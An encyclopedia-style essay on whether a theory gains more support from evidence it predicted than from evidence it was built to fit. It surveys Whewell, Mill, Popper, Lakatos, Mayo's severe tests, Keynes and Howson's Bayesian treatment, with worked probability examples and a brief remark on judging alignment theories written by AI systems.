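# Prediction and accommodation: whether a theory earns more credit for evidence it foresaw than for evidence it was built to fit

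## What the dispute is about

Predictivism is the view, in the philosophy of science, that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. Here, an accommodation is a match with evidence that the author built the theory to fit, and a prediction is a match with any other evidence, even evidence that was already known. Leibniz held a predictivist view as early as 1678, and *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher 1988) lists Huygens, Peirce, Duhem, Popper and Kuhn among those who later agreed with him. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought the view was mistaken. The outcome of the dispute determines whether someone judging a theory has to ask how its author arrived at it.

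In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus (2013) illustrate the problem with three scientists. One uses her theory to predict a surprising result, then runs the experiment and gets it. Another collects the evidence and then alters her theory to fit it. A third gathers the evidence in secret, alters her theory to fit it, and publicly announces that her new theory predicts the result, which then appears again.

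The third scientist lied, but it is hard to say what her lie misrepresented scientifically. Her data are genuine and her theory fits them. The repeat of the experiment shows her colleagues that the result is stable, and it would have shown this whatever she had told them beforehand. Yet Gardner, in *Predicting novel facts* (1982), thought such a lie "akin to fabricating experimental results". If he is right, she has claimed more support for her theory than it has, which is possible only if a predicted result supports a theory more than a result fitted afterwards. Douglas and Magnus call the opposite view accommodationism. On that view, the evidence supports all three scientists equally, and the lie concerned something incidental.

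In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes describes two financial advisers who explain the price changes of the past five years equally well, but one of them offered his explanation before the five years began. Most people would hire him. (The example slightly favors predictivism, since a client is choosing a person whose future advice matters, and a track record is relevant to that anyway.) But anyone who prefers his theory on these grounds is judging it by a fact about his life. Barnes calls this commitment biographicalism, and it is the main reason many philosophers reject predictivism, because what a theorist knew or intended seems to have no bearing on whether the theory is true. The paradox in Barnes's title is that predictivism looks obvious in the examples but absurd as a principle.

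### Three senses of novelty

Writers on the subject often say "novel evidence" where they mean predicted evidence, and they have not all meant the same thing by it.

Popper and Lakatos were concerned with temporal novelty. Evidence is temporally novel if nobody knew of it when the theorist proposed the theory. Barnes understandably finds it absurd that the strength of evidence should depend on when it was discovered. If it did, a measurement in an observatory's files would support a new theory more strongly if nobody had read it before the theory was proposed.

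In 1973 Elie Zahar, a philosopher working in Lakatos's tradition, shifted attention from when the evidence became known to its role in building the theory. Gardner later refined the idea and named it use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if the theorist knew about it.

Musgrave, in *Logical versus historical theories of confirmation* (1974), instead counts evidence as novel for a theory if it does not follow from the best rival theory. Barnes objects that this makes predictivism trivially true, because evidence obviously favours a theory more when no competitor can explain it.

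Mercury's orbit shows that evidence can be novel in one of these senses but not in another. The planet's perihelion, the point where it passes closest to the sun, advances slightly faster than Newtonian mechanics implied. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, so the evidence was not temporally novel. Zahar held that Einstein did not use it to construct the theory, which would make it use-novel, though Douglas and Magnus cite Earman and Glymour against him on the history. The evidence was also novel in Musgrave's sense because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) puts his point, Mercury's motion was not a straightforward consequence of Newton's theory.

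Newton's defenders could suppose that the sun is slightly flattened and choose the amount of flattening that gives Mercury's observed orbit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, the philosopher Colin Howson contrasted this theory, which merely accommodates the orbit, with relativity, which predicts it. So the same evidence can be a prediction for one theory and an accommodation for another. The flattened sun is also a problem for Musgrave's definition. With it added, Newton's theory implies Mercury's motion too, and whether the orbit is still novel for relativity depends on whether the patched theory counts as the best rival.

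Use-novelty has become the usual meaning, although what a theorist drew on is much harder to check than a date. A theorist who knew a result may have tailored the theory to it without noticing. Douglas and Magnus suggest treating doubtful cases as accommodations and giving them whatever weight accommodations deserve. If accommodations deserve none, this default would give no weight to any real predictions among the doubtful cases.

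### Whewell against Mill

The two sides first argued directly with each other in Victorian England. In the 1847 edition of his *Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences*, William Whewell held that a good hypothesis must predict phenomena that nobody has yet observed. When those predictions prove correct, he argued, chance cannot explain the agreement, and the hypothesis must contain a large portion of truth.

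Whewell ranked it even higher when a hypothesis explained a class of facts that its author had not contemplated in constructing it, which he called the consilience of inductions. Newton, for example, inferred universal gravitation from the way the sun, moon and planets disturb one another's motions, and the same force turned out to account for the precession of the equinoxes, an effect of the slow turning of the earth's axis. Astronomers had known about precession since antiquity. The evidence Whewell prized most was therefore use-novel, although his talk of foretelling can suggest that he believed in temporal novelty.

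Mill wrote in his *System of Logic* in 1843 that fulfilled predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should lay stress on them. He had in mind the wave theory of light, from which physicists had worked out that two rays could meet and produce darkness. Mill reasoned that if the laws of light already agree with the laws of a vibrating fluid in many respects, nobody should be surprised when they agree in one more. He thought the agreement showed that the two sets of laws partly coincide, but not that light is a vibration in a fluid.

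In *Of induction*, his 1849 reply to Mill, Whewell compared successful prediction to reading a partly hidden inscription. If someone copies a long inscription whose last half-dozen letters are covered, guesses those letters, and proves right when the cover comes off, Whewell argued, that person has surely understood it. Mill answered in a later edition of *A System of Logic* that a mistaken reading that made sense of all the visible letters would probably get the few hidden ones right as well.

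Some of Whewell's examples support Mill's position better than his own. Whewell credited the ancient theory of epicycles, which moved the planets on circles upon circles, with correct forecasts of eclipses. He also accepted that the chemistry of phlogiston, a supposed substance that burning bodies give off, had let chemists predict the results of many untried combinations. He knew that both theories were false. He defended the epicycles by arguing that their successes proved them true "to a great extent", which is close to what Mill was prepared to say about waves of light.

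Whewell defended the value of prediction by appealing to chance, and he remarked that a theorist can often adjust a hypothesis to new facts as they come in. Barnes, following the historian Larry Laudan, is therefore a little hard on him in complaining that he never explained why prediction should matter. But Whewell did not address the worry that when a theorist learned of the evidence is a fact about the theorist's biography, which may have no bearing on how well the evidence supports the theory.

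### Strong and weak, global and local

Predictivists also disagree with one another, partly about how often the claim holds. Global predictivism holds that prediction always beats accommodation, while local predictivism holds that it does so only in some cases. The global view is hard to defend without qualification. Someone who counts the chairs in a room and then reports that there are forty has built the claim to fit the count, but nobody believes it any less for that reason.

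Predictivists also disagree about why prediction has an advantage. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself, whatever else is known about the theory, while weak predictivism holds that it matters as a sign of some other merit, such as a reliable method of producing theories or freedom from overfitting. A theory overfits when it follows its data so closely that it copies their chance errors and forecasts new data worse. The two positions differ in practice when someone can check for the other merit directly. Douglas and Magnus give the example of Harker, who regards prediction as a fallible sign of explanatory power. He thinks scientists no longer need the sign where they can assess explanatory power for themselves, whereas a strong predictivist would still give credit for the prediction.

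These distinctions can combine in any way. Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz describe a view of Schindler's that is both local and weak: predictions count for more only in contexts where they show that the theory has correctly identified a coherence among the facts. The null support thesis, which Popper and Lakatos accepted, is about as strong and global as a view can be, since it holds that evidence used to build a theory gives it no support. Few predictivists now hold a view this strong. Douglas and Magnus prefer a pluralist position, on which prediction is a sign of different merits in different settings and no single merit accounts for its value.

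### Bayes' rule and the predictivist inequality

Much of the later argument uses probabilities. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, begins from credences, numbers between zero and one that measure how strongly a person expects a hypothesis to be true. Bayes' rule gives the new credence once evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

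odds on H after E = odds on H before E × [ P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H) ]

The quantity in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

Suppose a chemist gives a new theory a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. A certain mixture has a 90% chance of turning blue if the theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The mixture turns blue. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 10, or 9, so the odds rise to 9 to 4 and the probability to about 69%. If the mixture had a 60% chance of turning blue when the theory was false, instead of 10%, the ratio would be 1.5 and the probability would rise only to about 27%.

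Whewell and Mill in effect disagreed about how likely the evidence would be if the theory were false. Whewell thought it would be very unlikely, because he could not see how a false theory would correctly predict facts that had not yet been tested. Mill thought it would be fairly likely for any theory that had already fitted everything else.

Nothing in the chemist's sum records whether she knew about the blue mixture when she proposed the theory. Several philosophers concluded from this that Bayesian reasoning leaves no room for predictivism. The probability of H given E, they pointed out, depends on H and E alone. Maher accepts the premise and rejects the conclusion. A person may know more than E, and in particular may know whether the theorist had E to work with, and nothing prevents that knowledge from being part of the evidence too. Let U stand for the proposition that the theorist used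 E in building H. Predictivism then becomes an inequality:

P(H given E and not-U) > P(H given E and U)

In words, given the same evidence, the theory is more probable if its author did not use that evidence to build it than if the author did. Maher argues that, under certain assumptions, the inequality holds because successful prediction is a sign of a reliable method.

The chemist's example illustrates what the inequality requires. After the mixture turns blue, her odds that the theory is true are 9 to 4. We can assume that, among theories that fit the blue mixture, 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones came from authors who had not used that result. If she learns that her theory's author did not use it, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3, which raises her odds to 27 to 4, a probability of about 87%. If she learns that the author did use it, the ratio is 40 ÷ 80, or one half,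 which lowers her odds to 9 to 8, a probability of about 53%.

The percentages are invented, but in general the inequality holds exactly when true theories that fit the evidence are more likely than false theories that fit it to have come from authors who did not use it. If the two are equally likely, the theory's history makes no difference, and accommodationism is right about that case. In the example, the accommodated evidence still raised the theory's probability from 20% to 53%. The inequality is therefore compatible with accommodated evidence giving considerable support, and arguments against the null support thesis do not refute the inequality.

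But applying it requires knowing whether U is true, which can be especially hard when the author is an AI system. An alignment theory is a general account of what makes AI systems pursue, or fail to pursue, the aims their developers intend. If an AI system writes one, its training data may already contain much of the published evidence about how such systems behave, and the people deciding whether to rely on the theory may have no easy way to tell which of that evidence shaped it.

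## Popper, Lakatos and Mayo: evidence counts when it could have gone against the theory

Karl Popper denied that evidence can make a theory more probable, so he would have rejected the predictivist inequality. He still ranked prediction above accommodation, because he thought agreement with the facts counts in a theory's favor only if the facts could have turned out otherwise and refuted it.

### Risky predictions and ad hoc rescues

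According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper became convinced as a young man that Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis were not sciences. Their followers could adjust their explanations afterwards to fit any event, so no event could show that they were wrong. But Einstein's theory of relativity implied that starlight bends by a definite amount as it passes the sun, and astronomers might have found that it does not. Popper called theories that observations could refute in this way falsifiable, and he used falsifiability to distinguish scientific theories from others.

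Popper held that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions. A prediction is risky, in his sense, if people unaware of the theory would have expected a result that would refute it. This condition is about what people expected, though writers usually take him to have required temporal novelty. He seems to have noticed the difference. In *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo reports a letter in which he favoured a condition close to Musgrave's, that no existing hypothesis predicted the evidence.

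A theorist who meets a contrary result can often save the theory by adding an assumption. Popper called the assumption ad hoc if its only purpose is to explain one particular difficulty and nobody can test it independently. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, discusses Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that great cataclysms had struck the earth within recorded history. Some peoples had kept careful records that mentioned no cataclysm, and Velikovsky proposed that they had suffered collective amnesia. The only sign of the amnesia was the gap in the records it was meant to explain.

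Popper gave two reasons for distrusting such moves. The first was that they are circular, since the theorist explains the gap by the amnesia and then cites the gap as the only evidence for the amnesia. This objection is weak because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, following Bamford, a circular proof needs each claim to be evidence for the other, and the amnesia explains the gap without being evidence for it. Popper's better reason was that science should aim at theories that rule out more and more. Once Velikovsky added the amnesia, missing records could no longer count against his theory, and he offered no new test to replace them.

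### Corroboration

Popper used the word "corroboration" for what a theory gains by surviving a risky test. Hugh Parton, a New Zealand soil chemist, had suggested it to him. According to the blog post *A check on the problem re corroboration and confirmation* (2013), Popper wanted to distance himself from Rudolf Carnap, who used "degree of confirmation" to mean a probability. Vincent (1963), in *Corroboration and Probability*, quotes Popper's claim to have mathematically refuted every theory that equates corroboration with probability, including Keynes's.

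Popper could not rank theories by probability, because that would favor more cautious claims. The claim that all planets move in ellipses cannot be more probable than the claim that Mars does, because it cannot be true unless Mars does. Popper preferred the bolder claim about all planets because it has more ways to fail, so astronomers can test it more harshly.

Popper accepted David Hume's argument that past observations give no support to claims about unobserved cases, and he concluded that no success, however surprising, makes a theory even slightly more probable. His acceptance of the null support thesis is therefore less striking than it sounds, because he thought that predicted evidence doesn't make a theory more probable either.

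This is a serious difficulty for anyone who has to rely on a theory. Suppose engineers designing a bridge have two theories of how steel weakens under repeated loads, one that has survived a hundred risky tests and one that nobody has tested. The engineers will use the tested theory, and Popper agreed that people should "tentatively accept" theories that survive testing. But if corroboration is only a report on past tests, it gives the engineers no reason to expect the theory to be right about their bridge. Popper explained why scientists should test theories and drop the ones that fail, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Wesley Salmon, concludes that he could not reconcile his advice to accept the survivors with his rejection of induction.

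### Lakatos's research programmes

Imre Lakatos, who taught alongside Popper at the London School of Economics, saw that scientists seldom drop a theory when one result goes against it. They keep some of its claims and change others. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters keep throughout, and a protective belt of assumptions that they alter to bring the core into line with the data.

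Early in the nineteenth century, for instance, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws, which were the hard core, and altered the belt by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune within a degree of where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet closer to the sun, but no such planet exists.

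Lakatos calls a programme theoretically progressive if each new theory in the series predicts some fact that nobody had expected, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions also prove correct. Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan were both theoretically progressive, but only the Neptune proposal was empirically progressive. A programme is degenerating when its supporters only adjust its auxiliary hypotheses to absorb results they already know about, as Velikovsky did.

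This explains why novel facts decide between programmes. Supporters of any programme can adjust its protective belt to fit the known facts, so two rivals may fit those facts equally well even if one of them is hopeless. But supporters cannot adjust the belt to fit a fact they have not learned. Lakatos held that one programme defeats another by being more empirically progressive over the long run. He set no limit on how long that might be, so supporters of a failing programme can always ask for more time.

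### Zahar's amendment

Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if it was previously unknown, which gave the wrong answer in well-known cases. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, gives the example of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Physicists had watched it for decades before Einstein and Smoluchowski explained it, yet they treated it as important evidence for the explanation.

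In his first wording of the amendment, Zahar counted a fact as novel if it was not part of the problem the theorist had set out to solve. Musgrave replied that if two scientists arrived at the same theory while working on different problems, the same evidence would then support it to different degrees. John Worrall, another member of Lakatos's school, tried to make the condition less personal by asking whether the theorist had used the fact to construct the theory. He hoped historians could settle this from papers and notebooks without guessing at anyone's motives.

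Philosophers have not always agreed on whether a piece of evidence was used to build a theory. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light accounted for the bright and dark bands that appear beside the shadow of a straight edge, a pattern already known when he developed the theory. Worrall counts the pattern as use-novel, meaning that Fresnel did not use it to build the theory, but the philosopher Ronald Giere holds that he did.

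Zahar also noticed that people who call a hypothesis ad hoc may be making quite different complaints, and he distinguished three:

- **No new consequences.** The hypothesis implies nothing testable beyond what its predecessor implied. This was Popper's complaint, and it applies to Velikovsky's amnesia.
- **No verified consequences.** The hypothesis makes new predictions, but none has yet succeeded. Le Verrier's planet near the sun was ad hoc in this sense, and so was Neptune until 1846.
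- **A poor fit with the programme.** The change goes against the spirit in which the programme's supporters develop their theories.

The phlogiston theory offers an example close to the last of these. Chemists found that some substances gain weight when they burn, although according to the theory they were losing phlogiston. A chemist could reply that phlogiston has negative weight, but nothing else in chemistry suggested that this was possible for any substance.

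### Giere's argument and Howson's urn

Giere, unlike Popper, believed that successful predictions do support theories. He nevertheless defended the null support thesis in the 1980s, with an argument that has the following steps:

1. A fit between a hypothesis and some evidence supports the hypothesis only if the fit would have been unlikely had the hypothesis been false.
2. If a theorist builds a hypothesis to fit the evidence, the two are bound to fit, no matter what.
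3. The fit would therefore have occurred even if the hypothesis had been false.
4. So evidence gives no support to a hypothesis that someone built to fit it.

Giere gave the example of Fresnel, who he believed would not have considered any model that gave the wrong pattern for straight edges. Any model Fresnel put forward was therefore almost certain to give the right pattern, whether or not the model was correct.

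Colin Howson objected that a stated hypothesis has a fixed content, so a given fact either contradicts it or does not, and it makes no sense to say the fact had a "chance" to contradict it. The experiment could have turned out differently, but that is equally true whether the theorist predicted the outcome or used it to build the hypothesis.

Howson also gave a counterexample. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets a black one 400 times. They conclude that between 37% and 43% of the tickets are black. They built this hypothesis entirely from the draws, yet the draws support it very well. If half the tickets were black, for example, the chance of drawing 400 or fewer black ones would be less than one in a billion.

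The null support thesis is therefore false as a general claim. The urn example relies on a background model in which each draw is independent and has the same probability of being black, so the only free parameter to estimate from the draws is the proportion of black tickets. Few scientific theories start with so much already agreed. But if Giere's argument were sound, it would also apply to the urn, so one of its steps must be wrong.

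### Severe tests

Mayo traces the mistake to an ambiguity in the words "no matter what". They can mean that the hypothesis will fit whatever the data turn out to be, which is true of every hypothesis built to fit the data, including the one about the urn. They can also mean that the hypothesis will fit whether or not it is true. Giere's conclusion requires the second meaning, which does not follow from the first.

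She illustrates the difference with the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Nineteen callers claimed responsibility within a day, all after the first news reports. Investigators found an identification number on a piece of the van and traced it to the man who had rented the vehicle. Both the callers and the investigators fitted their claims to evidence they already had. The callers' claims deserve almost no credit, because anybody could have phoned in after hearing the news. But the investigators' claim is strong, because the number would very probably have led them elsewhere if someone else had rented the van.

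Mayo therefore replaces novelty with severity. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and would very probably have fit them less well had it been false. She thinks Popper was seeking severity when he demanded risk, and that philosophers turned to novelty because evidence used to build a theory often tests it only weakly.

Mayo's simplest example is the average score of the students in her logic class on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. She adds up the scores, divides by the number of students, gets 1121, and hypothesizes that the class average is 1121. She built the hypothesis from the scores, and any set of scores would have given her a hypothesis that fitted them. But as long as the arithmetic is right, this procedure cannot produce a false hypothesis, so the test is as severe as a test can be, and it would be absurd to require a successful prediction as well.

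Few interesting hypotheses follow from the data by arithmetic, so Mayo adds the case of an opinion poll. If 45% of a random sample approve of the president and the margin of error is three points, the pollster reports that between 42% and 48% of the whole population approve. The report always fits the sample because the pollster builds it around the sample, yet with the usual margin such reports are correct about 95% of the time. Mayo contrasts this with a wishful pollster who announces at least 50% approval whatever the sample shows. This second method is faulty because it so readily gives false answers, and it would be just as faulty if the pollster had never looked at the sample.

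Mayo first asked how probable it is that a test passes its hypothesis, given that the hypothesis is false. In *Use-Novelty, Severity and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives*, Iseda (1999) pointed out that if a test passes every hypothesis it produces, it also passes every false one, so this probability is 1 whenever any of the hypotheses are false. If five of a hundred polls give the wrong range, for example, all hundred reports still fit their samples, including the five wrong ones. The small number Mayo needs is the share of all the polls that end in a false report, which is five in a hundred. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo 2008), she therefore stresses how rarely a good procedure produces a false hypothesis.

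Severity may also resolve the disagreement over Fresnel. The committee that judged his work had 125 measurements of the bands beside a straight edge, and in 115 of them theory and observation differed by no more than a hundredth of a millimetre. Mayo argues that the committee was impressed because such close agreement would have been very unlikely if the theory were badly wrong. If she is right, the committee did not need to know whether Fresnel had the pattern in mind when he developed the theory.

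Evidence that nobody used to build a theory can also test it poorly. Mayo quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who observed that a theorist making a true prediction does not know the experimental result, but the experimenter does know the theoretical one. An experimenter who knows what the answer should be may stop looking for errors after getting it. Mayo therefore treats novelty as an imperfect sign of a severe test, which makes her at most a weak predictivist.

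### Hunting for correlations

The arguments from severity so far have mostly defended accommodation, but severity can also count heavily against it. Mayo (1996) shows this in *Hunting and Snooping* with a study of infant training from the late 1940s. Freudian theories of the time held that some ways of nursing, weaning and toilet-training children were better than others, so the researchers compared parents' practices with their children's later personalities. They found, among other things, that children whose parents had not punished toilet accidents tended to have good relations at school, and that late bladder training was associated with little nail biting.

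Such results were statistically significant at the 5% level, which means that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large no more than 5% of the time. But the researchers ran 460 tests. Eighteen were significant, and eleven of those went in the direction the theories implied. If none of the practices had any effect, chance would be expected to produce about 23 significant results, roughly half of them in each direction, so the study found slightly fewer than expected by chance.

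A researcher who searches through many factors and reports the one that stands out has chosen the hypothesis to fit the data, just as the pollster did, but is more likely to make a false claim. Mayo imagines a comparison of breast-fed and bottle-fed children on twenty factors, none of which is connected with feeding. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no connection. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty show no connection is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So there is a 64% chance of at least one false discovery, and Mayo puts the severity of the test at only 0.36. If the researcher had named one factor beforehand and tested only that one, the chance of a false discovery would have been 5%.

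Mayo thinks researchers can sometimes choose their hypotheses after they look at the data, though many statisticians conclude that they never should. She condemns reporting a result that came out of a search as if the researcher had planned to test it all along. A researcher can instead correct for the search. One common method divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the twenty factors would have to reach 0.25%.

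### Hitchcock and Sober's complaint

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, accused Mayo of switching between two notions of severity to get the verdicts she wanted. In their example, which Mayo quotes, Marsha measures her desk with a tape measure and concludes that it is 150 centimetres wide, give or take one centimetre. She is very reliable with a tape measure, so Mayo ought to say that Marsha's conclusion has passed a severe test.

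One way to apply the criterion is to hold Marsha's conclusion fixed. If the desk were not about 150 centimetres wide, the tape would very probably not have read 150, so the test is severe. But the hunter's test is also severe if we hold its conclusion fixed in the same way. If feeding and that particular factor had no real connection, a correlation between them would have had only a 5% chance of appearing, and the other nineteen factors do not enter the calculation.

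The other way is to consider whatever conclusion the procedure would have produced. The hunter then fails, because a search through twenty factors will probably find something. Marsha also fails, because she would have reported a width that matched her tape measure however wide the desk was. Mayo seems to need the fixed reading for the desk and the variable reading for the hunt.

Mayo replies that neither reading is hers. That Marsha would have reported 200 centimetres if the desk had been 200 centimetres wide is no objection to her, because it is what a good measurement should do. Mayo asks of both procedures how often they lead to false conclusions:

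| Question about the procedure | Marsha's desk | Hunting through twenty factors |
|---|---|---|
| Would this particular conclusion have fitted the data if it were false? | Very probably not: severe | Very probably not: severe |
| Would some conclusion or other have fitted the data? | Yes: not severe | Probably: not severe |
| How often does the procedure lead to a false conclusion? | Rarely: severe | Often, if no effect is real: not severe |

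Only the last question gives the right verdict in both columns, so the charge that Mayo has no single standard is wrong. But part of the complaint is still right, because she gets the figure of 64% only by treating all twenty tests as one procedure. If twenty laboratories had each tested one factor and only the successful one had published, it is unclear whether its test should count as one procedure or as a twentieth of a larger one. Mayo acknowledges that finding the relevant description of a procedure can take work, and that even in statistics there is often no general method for calculating how a search has affected the chance of error.

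### What severe tests leave open

Like Popper, Mayo does not assign probabilities to hypotheses. The 95% is how often the polling method gets it right, and any particular report is either right or wrong. But she can tell the engineers that they have reason to rely on a result when the method that produced it rarely errs. Popper could not give them this answer because it assumes that the method will keep working as it has, and he was not entitled to assume that after accepting Hume's argument.

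Severe testing also works better for small claims than for large ones. A test is severe only if it would probably have exposed the ways the hypothesis could be false, and a general theory can be false in many ways. Mayo accepts that even reliable measurements of how starlight bends severely tested only one part of general relativity. The manuscript *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* (2013) argues that severe tests of high-level theories are impossible, and that Mayo's proposals for learning about such theories through severe tests are unpromising. If that is correct, the engineers can trust a severely tested claim about the kinds of steel and load already tried, but they would need some other argument to trust everything else the theory implies.

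## Keynes, Howson and Worrall: only the content of theory and evidence matters

Keynes, Howson and, in his later work, Worrall hold that a theory's support depends only on the content of the theory, the evidence and background knowledge. On their view, engineers who had a theory of steel, the test results and the relevant background knowledge could ignore how anyone arrived at the theory. Mayo, by contrast, judges evidence partly by the procedure that produced the hypothesis.

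### Keynes's explanation

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people were crediting prediction for the earlier reasons that usually accompany it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, a theorist who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data normally has some reason for it already. If the data agree, both that reason and the data support the hypothesis, while a hypothesis built to fit the data may have only the data in its favor.

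Suppose a doctor knows from animal studies that a drug relaxes the arteries, and proposes that it will lower patients' blood pressure. A trial finds that it does. A colleague who doesn't know about the animal studies then proposes the same hypothesis to fit the trial results. The doctor has better grounds for believing it until the colleague reads the animal studies. Then both have the same grounds, and on Keynes's view the hypothesis is equally probable for both. He added that if a hypothesis was merely a guess, the luck of having made it early adds nothing to its value.

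Keynes was less hostile to prediction than he sounds. If hypotheses proposed before the evidence is known commonly have reasons behind them, someone who cannot find out a theorist's reasons can treat an early proposal as a sign that the theorist had some. A weak predictivist could accept this, and Keynes's argument rules out only strong predictivism.

### Howson's free parameter

Howson (1989), in *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, discusses a question the philosopher Carl Hempel asked about Johann Balmer. Balmer found a formula for some of the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, and the formula also gave wavelengths he did not know about. Hempel asked whether these would have supported the formula as strongly if they had been among Balmer's data from the start. If only content matters, they would have, because the formula and the wavelengths are the same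 in either case.

Howson still had to explain why theories adjusted to fit the evidence so often seem worse. His explanation concerns free parameters, and can be illustrated with invented numbers. Two frameworks, A and B, each have a 5% probability of being correct. A implies that a certain measurement will give 7. B has a free parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which implies a 7. There is a 90% probability that neither framework is correct, and in that case the chance of a 7 is 5%.

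The overall chance of a 7 is therefore 5% from A, 0.5% from B and 4.5% from everything else, or 10% in all. The measurement gives 7. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance of a 7 on that hypothesis and divides by 10%:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a 7 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| B, with the value that fits | 0.5% | 100% | 5% |
| B, with any other value | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
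| Neither | 90% | 5% | 45% |

A and the fitted version of B both imply the result exactly, yet A ends up ten times more probable. The calculation doesn't depend on when anyone proposed either theory, so the figures would be the same if B's supporters had guessed the right value before the measurement. B does worse because its probability was divided among ten values, nine of which turned out to be wrong.

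Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, gives the general result. Under a mild independence assumption, the fitted version ends with the probability that its framework had before anyone set the parameter, which here is 5%. If the two frameworks start out equally probable, the one that needed no fitting gains more probability than the fitted version, by a factor of one divided by the probability of the evidence, so its advantage is larger when the evidence is more surprising. In the example, A gains 45 percentage points and the fitted version of B gains 4.5.

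Howson is willing to call this a virtue of prediction in itself, but anyone can identify it by comparing the two theories, without knowing about their authors. It also depends on the theories' initial probabilities. If A had begun with less than a tenth of B's probability, the fitted version of B would have ended up more probable than A.

### The problem of old evidence

The calculation gave the measurement a 10% chance of being 7. But by the time anyone fits B to the result, they already know it, and someone who is certain of a fact ought to give it a probability of 1. Bayes' rule can be written as

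P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E)

If E already has a probability of 1, it also has a probability of 1 given H, so the right-hand side is just P(H). Known evidence then seems unable to support any theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty for Bayesians in 1980, and it became known as the problem of old evidence.

The difficulty goes further than the null support thesis, because it applies even to known evidence that the theorist did not use. It implies that Mercury's orbit could not have supported general relativity. Yet Einstein wrote that he had heart palpitations when he found that his theory gave the right motion, and Howson (2017) says in *Putting on the Garber Style* that physicists regard Mercury as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests.

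Howson and his co-author Peter Urbach used to answer that people should calculate as if they lacked the evidence but kept the rest of their knowledge. This advice is natural but hard to follow. For example, astronomers would have had no reason to search for a planet inside Mercury's orbit without the facts about Mercury, so it is unclear whether someone who sets those facts aside should also set aside the results of that search. Howson eventually gave up the answer, partly because evidence can be too entangled with other knowledge to remove. He also came to think that the answer contradicted the theory he was defending, because probabilities that describe what a person actually believes cannot also describe what she would believe if she knew less.

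In 2017 he proposed that probabilities should instead measure how plausible one statement makes another. How plausible Newton's mechanics makes a given motion of Mercury does not depend on whether anyone has observed that motion. Astronomers had measured an unexplained advance in Mercury's perihelion of 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take five, and relativity implied 43. Given the known planets, Newton's mechanics made such a measurement extremely improbable. The likelihood ratio therefore strongly favored relativity, even though the evidence was old.

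Mercury's motion was already known, so the philosopher Daniel Garber had suggested that the support for relativity came from Einstein's discovery that the theory implied that motion. Howson accepts that the discovery made people more confident in relativity, but he points out that a drug could do the same, and nobody would call the drug evidence for the theory.

Howson's solution depends heavily on how probable a theory was before the evidence. He imagines someone tossing a coin 100 times and then proposing a hypothesis that combines the observed number of heads with the claim that most of the moon is made of green cheese. This hypothesis implies the result, so its likelihood ratio against the fair-coin hypothesis is large. The tosses fail to support it only because its initial probability is tiny.

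Howson would base initial probabilities on signs such as simplicity and on expert judgment, and he admits that these do not yield exact figures. This imprecision hardly matters for Mercury, where the likelihood ratio is so large that any reasonable initial probability leads to much the same conclusion. With a ratio of 3 or 4, two careful people with different initial probabilities could disagree about whether to believe the same theory on the same evidence.

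### When a theory's origin matters

Paul Horwich, in *Probability and Evidence* (1982), gave a direct argument that a theory's history is irrelevant, which Maher reports. If we learn that a theorist required a theory to fit certain data, we learn that the theory fits them. Horwich claims that we learn nothing else that bears on whether the theory is true, so it is exactly as probable as a theory that fits the same data without being required to. Maher replies that this begs the question, because predictivists believe that the requirement itself bears on whether the theory is true, and Horwich only asserts that it does not.

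Horwich also offered an analogy. He owns a green car and wonders whether the previous owner painted it a green that nobody can remove. He had insisted on buying a green car, but to him this seems relevant only because it implies that the car is green. Maher points out that it also implies the car was already green when Horwich bought it, which makes it more probable that the previous owner painted it. Maher concludes that the analogy supports predictivism, if it works at all. But the analogy seems to favor accommodation, since insisting on a green car corresponds to requiring a theory to fit, and the insistence raised the probability. It still undermines Horwich's argument, because it shows that a requirement can carry information beyond the fit itself.

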